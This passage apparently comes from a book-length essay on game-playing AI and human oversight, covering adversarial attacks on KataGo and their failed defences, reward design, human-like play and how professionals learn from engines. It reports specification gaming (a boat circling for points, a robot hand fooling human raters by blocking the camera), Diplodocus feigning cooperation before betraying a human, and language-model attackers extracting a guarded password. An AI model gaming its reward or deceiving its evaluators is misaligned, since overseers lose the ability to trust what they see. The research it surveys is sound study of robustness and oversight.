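In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind ran a more controlled version of the experiment in chess. They trained versions of AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles that strong engines misjudge. One, the Penrose set, is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed a position in which Black has far more pieces but the pawns are locked. White can draw by moving its king to light squares. AlphaZero's value network predicted that White would win, but its search predicted that White would lose.

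The Penrose set has 53 positions, and the program had to judge whether each was a win, a draw or a loss. The other set, the Challenge set, required long sequences of correct moves. Zahavy and colleagues started half of the training games from the normal opening position and half from the puzzles, without giving AlphaZero the solutions. They then added further changes one at a time:

| How AlphaZero trained | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
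|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games started from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Some games started partway through Challenge solutions | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random move choice early in each game | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Some Penrose positions started closer to a draw under the 50-move rule | 94.11% | 100% |

The third row helps answer the question Wu's single run left open. When a solution has many steps, starting some games partway through gives the program practice on later steps that it would otherwise seldom reach. This is probably also why the human variations of problem 120 were useful, although the gain in chess came from a small set of puzzles.

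The baseline was a version of AlphaZero with a short training run, which makes the improvement look larger. A version with a longer run and 100 times as much search solved about 45% of the Penrose set without practising on the puzzles. More computing power therefore helped considerably on its own, but much less than practice on the right positions.

The table also includes results for positions the program had practised. In a separate experiment, Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 of the Penrose positions and tested it on the other 17, which included variations of the same ideas. It solved 15. When they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations and trained it only on the rest, it then solved 2 of 17, although the training set still contained another Penrose position built on a similar idea. The extra training helped with positions very similar to the practice ones but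 taught the program very little about the general idea that a locked position can be a draw.

People found these weaknesses. Chess players had composed many of the puzzles to trick computers, and DeepMind's researchers added variations. As with problem 120, people understood the positions well enough to see that AlphaZero was wrong, but it worked out the corrections itself.

### Weaknesses that opponents and programs find

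Libratus, a poker program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals in a 20-day match of two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. Players can bet almost any amount, so Libratus had prepared its strategy using a limited selection of bet sizes. Each night it looked for bets that the professionals often made and that were far from the sizes it had studied, and computed better responses to them for the following days. The professionals were looking for weaknesses to exploit, so their bets helped show which gaps were worth repairing. An algorithm chose which gaps to work on, so nobody had to recognise a mistake or select a position by hand.

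AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, automated more of the search. In the version published in 2019, some of the programs in training were *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the others. Some exploiters played against the current main programs, and others looked for weaknesses across the whole population. The main programs then learned to beat the exploiters by playing against them. AlphaStar had first learned from human games, and people designed the roles, but during this stage the programs found one another's weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server.

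An exploiter resembles the adversary that beat KataGo, except that AlphaStar's main programs could learn from their losses during training. Exploiters and adversaries can both find weaknesses that no person has noticed. But they learn by winning whole games, so they find only weaknesses that they can steer an opponent into. No opponent could force KataGo from the empty board into problem 120, so finding it would not have helped an exploiter win. KataGo practised those positions because people had been studying them for their own sake.

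## How far extra training repairs a weakness

After Wang's team published the cyclic attack, KataGo's developers could counter it by starting training games from cyclic positions. The program might then handle only the positions it has practised, or it might learn to judge surrounded loops correctly in general. A more ambitious goal is general robustness, where nobody can use a small amount of compute to train an adversary that beats the program by any route.

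*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, usually with another version of the cyclic attack. The defences failed even though Go should favour them, because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an opponent can attack it only with legal moves, and a novice can learn in minutes how to escape the cyclic attack.

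### Cyclic positions added by hand

From December 2022, David Wu had KataGo start a few of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. A player in the Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* put the share at roughly 0.08% of games. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other kinds of cyclic position.

In the same thread, Wu explained that the networks learned the end of a cyclic fight before the beginning. A network can't learn the move that starts capturing a loop while it still rates the loop as safe a few moves later. It first has to learn the later steps, such as filling the remaining liberties. About 21 networks into this training, one network seemed to need around 5,000 search visits to find a key move, and its successor needed about 500.

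By May 2023 the original adversary was no longer much of a threat. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page of results from Wang's team, KataGo beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games, or 94%, without any search. The undefended network had lost every such game. But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against the repaired network, it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues later found the same pattern twice more:

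| KataGo network | Earlier adversary's win rate | New cyclic adversary, 4,096 visits | New cyclic adversary, deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 6% (no search) | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The earlier adversary is the original one in the first two rows and the one that had beaten the December 2023 network in the last row. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that second adversary's games to the training, which cut the adversary's win rate from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won by getting KataGo to form a larger, oblong loop.

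Training on hand-made positions therefore fixed the specific examples quickly but did not remove the whole class of weakness, though it seemed to narrow it. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had stopped many other shapes from working.

People could also still carry out the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended program by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against the December network at 512 visits. The version with the larger loop worked on the third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

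### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early copy that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attack depends on *superko*, a rule that prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has a single stone in an area where the adversary's group is nearly dead. It pointlessly adds a second stone, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone of its own. KataGo would normally capture that stone back, but superko forbids this because it would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added its second stone. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye, which keeps its group alive.

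*Positional adversarial training*, the researchers' collection of these games, follows one game from start to finish. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it gave away two stones for the first time, which did no harm. It kept giving away stones, and after move 263 the adversary had one eye at the top of the board, so giving away more there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did that at move 344, made a similar mistake on the left at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

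Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong summary of the study. The choice of superko rule doesn't matter in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the one in the gift attack are also fairly common in real games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the adversary's positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from all the cases where the rule was irrelevant. The network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, so it had information about the exception but lacked practice with it.

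The mistake that the gift attack exploits lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it much more easily than the mistake behind the cyclic attack. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could copy the attack only when KataGo used a single visit. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

The cyclic training probably did not cause this weakness, since Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions. It had apparently gone unnoticed for years. That is a bad sign for general robustness, because nobody can choose practice positions for a flaw they don't know about.

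### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence trains KataGo and the adversary in turn, so nobody has to compose positions. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo network from 2022 and the original adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength. Once its win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They repeated this for nine rounds.

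KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, 59% at 4,096 and 90% with fewer visits. Training all nine adversaries took 26% as much computation as training KataGo to defend against them.

All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks. One put a very large group inside the loop, others included *kos*, where the players can take turns recapturing a stone, and the last used a small diamond of stones. A human player would barely notice the difference, because capturing the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop works against all of them. The network evidently had not learned this general defence.

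The ninth adversary had the advantage of eight earlier rounds against the same opponent. To test an adversary without that advantage, Tseng and colleagues trained a new one against only the final defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary and opened its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

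These percentages understate how much computation the attacks took relative to the defence. The researchers measured computation in GPU-days, each a day's work by one V100 graphics processor. The defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes about 21,700 for KataGo's original training and about 6,300 for the adversaries it practised against. Training the defender itself through all nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of the 1,401 that the fresh adversary needed. The nine adversaries trained during the rounds took 5,114. Finding an attack therefore took much more computation than learning to stop it, and the computation needed to find attacks limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

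The defence also reduced playing strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 Elo points weaker than the undefended network and lost 66% of their games, although it was still clearly superhuman.

### Changing the network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suggestion that the weakness comes from convolution, which passes information only between neighbouring points. They built a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a network that divides the board into small patches and passes information directly between any two of them, and trained it entirely by self-play.

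The transformer is estimated to play at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. Using 65,536, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after Ryan Li played the flying dagger, a complicated opening that KataGo had needed human-selected positions to learn. The transformer had not trained on those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness.

The original adversary had never played against this transformer, but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also composed a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning but White had some stones in a loop. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate of White's chance fell to 1.7%.

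Convolution therefore can't fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, though deep learning in general may also be responsible. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and the one they tested had far less training than KataGo.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers. Both played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a loop. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. Both networks were small and had learned from human games, and nobody retrained the adversary against them. After its extra training, KataGo also did well against the original adversary but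 lost to a retrained one, so this result is only weak evidence of how the mixed network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

### How discouraging the results are

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. They argue that if a superhuman program can't be made robust in Go, systems in messier settings will probably be even harder to protect.

Later attacks did take more compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, while the one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671, including the earlier adversaries it built on, and won less often. But the compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled between the networks these two adversaries attacked. The repairs also added much less work for attackers who had kept up than for those starting from scratch. An attacker who already had the adversary from May 2023 needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat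 the May 2024 network.

Search is a more practical protection. At 4,096 visits, the defender from the nine rounds almost always beat the two outsiders. That is far more search than the December 2023 network needs for ordinary play, since it is already superhuman at about 64 visits. But the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, and the fresh adversary might have done the same with more training. The strongest cyclic adversaries kept winning at 65,536 visits. Extra search helped the defended programs less against these adversaries than against fixed copies of themselves.

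Whether more examples would eventually repair the whole class depends on how much the network learns from each one. Wu lists some ways cyclic fights differ. The loop may have a large eye, a small one or none, and its connections may be loose or solid. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The loop may be racing an outside group for liberties, making eyes, or both. These features allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, before counting the size of the loop or the liberties of each group. Nine rounds of training could cover only a few of them.

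The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played before. That network and the adversary's original target had received different defensive training but still shared some weaknesses.

Programmers have done better when they could write the general rule into the code. Wu explained in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that KataGo reads basic ladders correctly because its code contains explicit logic for them. A ladder is a nearly forced sequence, so a short calculation can follow it to the end. A cyclic fight offers many more choices, so similar logic is probably much harder to write.

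Tseng and colleagues also define a standard relevant to overrides. They call a system *human-robust* if an all-knowing observer could never get a consistently much better result by handing a decision to a person of ordinary skill. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could defeat the attacks almost every time, by capturing the stones inside the loop or by not offering the gift.

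The observer in this definition knows when to step in, which is the hardest part of overriding a stronger system. For cyclic attacks, a person can partly judge this by watching for surrounded loops, and doing so was still useful after the system had more than a year of extra training on cyclic positions. No player had a comparable warning sign for the gift attack before an adversary revealed it.

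### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has since started using transformer networks. According to its public training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the main self-play run began switching to them in late August. By mid-November, KataGo's strongest reliably rated network was a transformer. The developers think training problems are probably still holding these networks back.

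In *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei, which adopted the new network in August, reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is encouraging, but the company was promoting its own service, and ordinary fights are a poor test of cyclic ones. KataGo's ratings can't settle whether the network handles cyclic fights better either, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks.

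As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results for an adversary trained against the new transformer networks. Given what Ju and colleagues found, these networks may well handle loops better than their predecessors. But every defended Go program that researchers have attacked with a newly trained adversary has lost to it, so these networks would probably lose too.

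## Changing what the system plays for

The defences described so far were all meant to make KataGo win positions it had been losing. People can also change what a program plays for. They might decide that a win by 20 points is worth more than a win by one, or that chess would be better without castling. People override a move or send a position for extra training when they suspect that the program has misjudged how to win, but changing what it plays for could be a good idea even if the program were right about every position.

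The arithmetic of overrides therefore doesn't apply here. A beginner can set an aim as well as a champion can, because the program supplies the skill. The person only has to know what they want and express it in a form that training or search can use, although people often express it wrongly.

### Points as well as wins

A program that maximises only its chance of winning has no reason to prefer a win by 50 points to a win by half a point. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why such a program plays badly once either side is far ahead. They model a player's chance of winning as

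P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead in points, β is how certain that lead is, and x is any number of bonus points. Suppose β is 0.3 and a move would lose the program two points. In an even game, the move cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 35%. If the program is already 20 points behind, the same move cuts the chance from 0.25% to 0.14%, a difference that small errors in the estimates can easily hide. The program may then play the bad move as readily as a good one.

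This matters little if only the result counts. It is a nuisance for someone studying the endgame and a more serious problem in handicap games, where the stronger player gives the opponent free moves at the start. The stronger player begins far behind and has to stay close enough to benefit from the opponent's mistakes.

Wu dealt with this in KataGo by rewarding points as well as wins. If x is now KataGo's final lead in points, the search maximises the average of

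u = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the lead KataGo predicts at the start of the search, and c sets how much weight the score gets. Wu began the main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctan curve is steepest near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so KataGo gains more from picking up a few likely points than from gambling on a huge swing.

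In the example above, the two wasted points now lower the second term by about 0.025 whether or not the game is close. The first term falls by 0.29 in the even game and by 0.002 when KataGo is 20 points behind. Points therefore determine KataGo's choice of move mainly when the winner is nearly certain.

The reward for points can also lead KataGo to accept a lower chance of winning. With c at 0.4 on a full-sized board, ten extra points can count as much as about six percentage points of winning chance. Wu chose that tradeoff, and a stronger player could not have told him the correct one, because it depends on what people want from the program. None of the comparison runs in Wu's paper isolates the reward for points, so its effect on the number of games won is unknown.

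Morandin and colleagues instead built a program, also called SAI, that can evaluate moves as if bonus points had made the game closer, so that the moves again differ in their chances of winning. On a 9×9 board, it beat a player of professional strength while giving its opponent six extra points.

Pursuing strength alone may make a system less useful to people. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists, under September 2025, a volunteer's small network that appears to have been tuned to beat superhuman opponents. According to the page, the network might play poor moves when behind and might not suit people who want to review their games.

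### New rules for chess

Changing the rules alters the aim more drastically. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, argued publicly for chess without castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns, because professional games were ending in draws too often and some finished while both players were still following analysis they had prepared at home. In the past, players could only learn how a new rule affected the game by playing under it for years.

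Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, worked with Kramnik to test nine rule changes. They trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each one, then had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute. These are some of the results:

| Rules | White's average score at one minute per move | Plausible ways to play the first ten moves each |
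|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 50.8% | 2.6 trillion |
| No castling | 51.3% | 1.0 trillion |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 51.1% | 4.0 trillion |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere ("torpedo") | 54.0% | 1.3 trillion |
| Pawns can also step back one square | 50.1% | 107 trillion |
| Pawns can never advance two squares | 50.3% | 82,400 trillion |

The last column is estimated from how widely AlphaZero's policy network spreads its probabilities over the opening moves. The first three rule changes in the table, along with a milder version of torpedo, produced the fewest draws, but they also gave White the largest advantage from moving first. Anyone who wants fewer draws therefore has to decide how much unfairness to accept. AlphaZero can estimate the draw rate and White's advantage, but how to balance them is a matter of taste.

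Kramnik would have had no realistic chance against AlphaZero under any of these rules. He contributed his judgement of whether the games were interesting, which Tomašev and colleagues considered important partly because they had no outside standard for measuring how well each network played. People have since tried one of the variants, chess without castling, at a January 2020 tournament in Chennai, India, where 89% of the games had a winner. That is encouraging for Kramnik's proposal, though any unfamiliar rules might produce decisive games for a while.

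The experiments also produced some odd play. One variant let players capture their own pieces, and about 1% of these self-captures removed the player's own queen, the strongest piece. Most of these queen captures were pointless and came in positions AlphaZero was already winning. AlphaZero was not rewarded for winning quickly or tidily, so losing the queen in these positions did not reduce its reward. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, it often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated.

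Training a new network from scratch isn't always necessary. A KataGo user called hzyhhzy adapted an existing network and the program's code to "kill-all" Go, in which Black typically starts with 17 to 20 stones and has to hold the entire board, while White needs only one living group to win.

### Playing like a person

People who want a practice partner or a teacher may prefer a program that plays as they do. The usual way to make an engine beatable is to limit its search, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that this does not make it play more like a human. They tested how well 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different search depth, predicted moves from online games. The stronger versions were more accurate for players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela predicted human moves better than Stockfish did, but none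 of its versions was especially accurate for players at a particular skill level.

Their alternative was Maia, the network that stood in for the human in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams. They trained nine versions on human games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and removed the search. Each version was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its band.

KataGo's developers released a similar network for Go in July 2024. It predicts the moves of players of different ranks and can imitate professionals from a chosen year. The developers suggest using it to find mistakes worth studying. If two mistakes lose the same number of points, a student probably learns less from reviewing the one that a somewhat stronger player would also have made.

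Imitation has a cost in strength. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the strongest Maia plays clearly worse than the people it imitates, except in very fast games. They combined imitation with search by having the program choose its move probabilities π to maximise

expected value − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is a model of human play and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of π × log(π/τ). D is zero when the program plays exactly as the model predicts, and it grows as the program favours moves that people seldom choose. If each move has a fixed value Q, the best π is proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ).

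Whoever sets λ decides how much strength the program gives up to play more like people. Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A has a value of 0.50 and B has a value of 0.60. With λ at 0.1, the program plays B 23% of the time and gets an average value of 0.523. With λ at 0.02, it plays B 94% of the time and gets 0.594. Always playing B would give 0.600, so the program gives up 0.077 with the larger λ and 0.006 with the smaller one.

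An ordinary tree search already does something close to this, because its bonus U favours moves that the policy network rates highly. The constant k corresponds to λ. Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 passes per move to Maia's strongest version and varied k. With k at 2, the program's accuracy in predicting the moves of players at its own level rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. With k at 0.5, the search followed its own evaluations more closely and accuracy fell to 52.4%. In both chess and Go, the program with well-chosen settings won more than 85% of its games against the same network without search. Some of the conflict between strength and human-likeness is therefore only apparent, probably because good players look ahead too.

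### Conventions that self-play does not learn

A program may need to play like a human when it depends on people's cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. They write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, so players form alliances, although only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

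Idealised self-play leads to an unexploitable strategy in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. For example, a support order works only if it exactly matches the ally's attack. Two allies can do well if they both always attack from the north or both always attack from the south, but they will fail if one attacks from each side. Copies of one program can settle on either convention, and nothing in their training makes them choose the one humans use.

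Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, saw this happen with DORA, a program they trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11%, less than the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%.

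Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start. Each DORA scored below 8% when placed alone among six copies of the other, so the two had evidently learned incompatible conventions. This counts against the explanation that DORA had found a better way to play that SearchBot was too weak to follow.

Jacob and colleagues give driving as another example. A driverless car at a four-way stop has to follow the conventions of human drivers, even if copies of the car would have settled on different ones among themselves.

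They also applied their human-likeness penalty to Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, their program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than a search with no penalty.

Bakhtin's team then built the penalty into self-play itself. The program Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trains with players whose λ varies, so some stay close to human play and others depart from it more freely. Diplodocus itself then plays with a low λ. The researchers compared it with programs that used human games in other ways, in games against a varied pool of Diplomacy programs:

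| Use of human games in training | Program | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | DORA | 13% |
| As a starting point | DNVI | 15% |
| To train imitators for the program to play against | BRBot | 18% |
| As a starting point, with a fixed network suggesting moves during self-play | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| As a penalty throughout self-play | Diplodocus, two versions | 28% and 29% |

Starting from human play helped little by itself, because further self-play moved the program away from human conventions. Keeping the human model in place throughout training worked much better.

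The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. Each program played only 50 games, too few to establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck.

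These gains depend on the other players, because following human conventions is a handicap when no one else does. An early version of DNVI-NPU scored 36% against six SearchBots but only 3% against six DORAs.

Playing like a human also doesn't make a program trustworthy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, of a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer to cooperate. Zijlstra began working with it and left himself slightly exposed, and it immediately launched a crippling attack. Training on human games had made its signals understandable, but its objective was still to win.

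### Self-play with language models

A language model can take part in self-play by writing the programs that compete. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested this in Car Tag, where one player chases another, and in Gandalf, where an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model while a defender protects it. After each contest, a language model received both sides' code and the result, then wrote a new player.

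People still supplied the game, the scoring and a simple first player for each side. They also set the rule for which new players to keep, and the researchers compared three such rules. Under the first, the model improved one player per side, judged only on performance. The second kept every player that differed enough from the earlier ones, however badly it played. The third also added any sufficiently different player, but a new player that resembled an existing one replaced it only if it performed better.

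The third rule gave the best overall results. In Car Tag, the first and third rules both produced players that outperformed strong human-designed strategies. In Gandalf, attackers written by the model broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the method could also fix the weaknesses they exposed. Rewarding novelty probably helped because a search that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck on a strategy that no small change makes better.

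This steering differs from the human-likeness penalty because the people did not say what the new strategies should look like. They also left a language model to judge novelty by comparing each new player with its closest predecessors. Both tests were simple simulations with a clear result, so they provide little evidence about tasks where people would struggle to write the scoring rule.

### Badly stated aims

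AlphaZero's wasted queens did no harm, because it still won. The consequences are worse when the stated aim differs from what people intended. In 2016, researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course.

The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. Better training would only have improved its circling. The program learned by trial and error in a fixed game, without self-play, but self-play does not prevent this kind of mistake.

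A spectator who had never played CoastRunners could see that the boat wasn't racing, but the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues also includes a failure that was harder to see. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. Instead of writing a scoring rule, they had people compare pairs of short video clips and choose the one that looked closer to success. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The people knew what they wanted, but they couldn't tell from a single camera angle whether the hand was grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

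## Whether people can learn to judge play above their own level

The people who compared clips of the robot hand judged better once the researchers made depth easier to see. A Go or chess player reviewing a stronger program already sees the whole board, so they would have to improve in some other way. They could study the program's play, consult advisers stronger than they are, or use their own imperfect answers to train a stronger model to judge for them.

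Studying a program can teach a player to predict its moves, or to understand them once it has shown how the game would continue. A reviewer needs to recognize a mistake before its consequences appear in the game, which is a different skill. A reviewer who learned to always give the system's answer would be right far more often than most people, but would never object to its errors.

### Professionals after AlphaGo

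Professional Go players have had several years to learn from programs that can beat them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the study compared KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its own chosen move with its estimate after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

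The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Moves played after superhuman programs arrived scored about 0.6 percentage points higher on average than earlier moves. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player now gives away about 18 percentage points less over the opening.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play differ from every earlier game in their data. Before the programs arrived, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

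Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the openings KataGo recommends, but probably not all of it. When Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had departed from all earlier sequences by move 21. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations improved too. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but such a sudden change after decades of stability is hard to explain in any other way.

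The study cannot measure whether professionals got better at catching KataGo's errors, because KataGo scored their moves. If a player found a refutation in the flying dagger opening that KataGo had missed, KataGo would score it as a mistake. The study also covers only the first 60 moves, which excludes most of the cyclic fights, because the adversary usually won those much later in the game.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They assigned strong links to areas whose forecasts shifted together. The *tension* of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. For example, two groups joined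 by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three groups all linked to one another at that strength have a tension of 2w.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, tension was roughly stable until 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and stayed above its pre-2007 level. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere. General improvement therefore doesn't explain the rise among professionals.

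Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled. The timing only partly supports this, because the rise in unsettled positions began around 2008, when the best Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so something else probably started it. Human players' error rates also kept climbing through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while the engines' stayed low. Professionals now enter complicated positions more willingly, but they still make more mistakes in them than the programs do, and presumably have more trouble reviewing them too.

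### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professionals mostly had to work out for themselves why the programs played as they did. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them directly.

When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in these numbers that separates the continuation AlphaZero's search preferred from the ones it rejected. They chose the v that minimises

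‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from positions in the preferred line and z⁻ from positions in a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero, which makes v more likely to represent a single idea. Schut and colleagues call such a direction a *concept*. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they searched only positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

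They then tested whether another program could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A further test checked whether AlphaZero's games represented each remaining concept better than human games did, and removed 27.1% of those left.

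Four grandmasters took part in the human study, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and main line for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages work out as follows:

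| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but one by only a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared practice on a concept with practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

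The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the area around Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was useful. The same grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for that concept and two in the last four.

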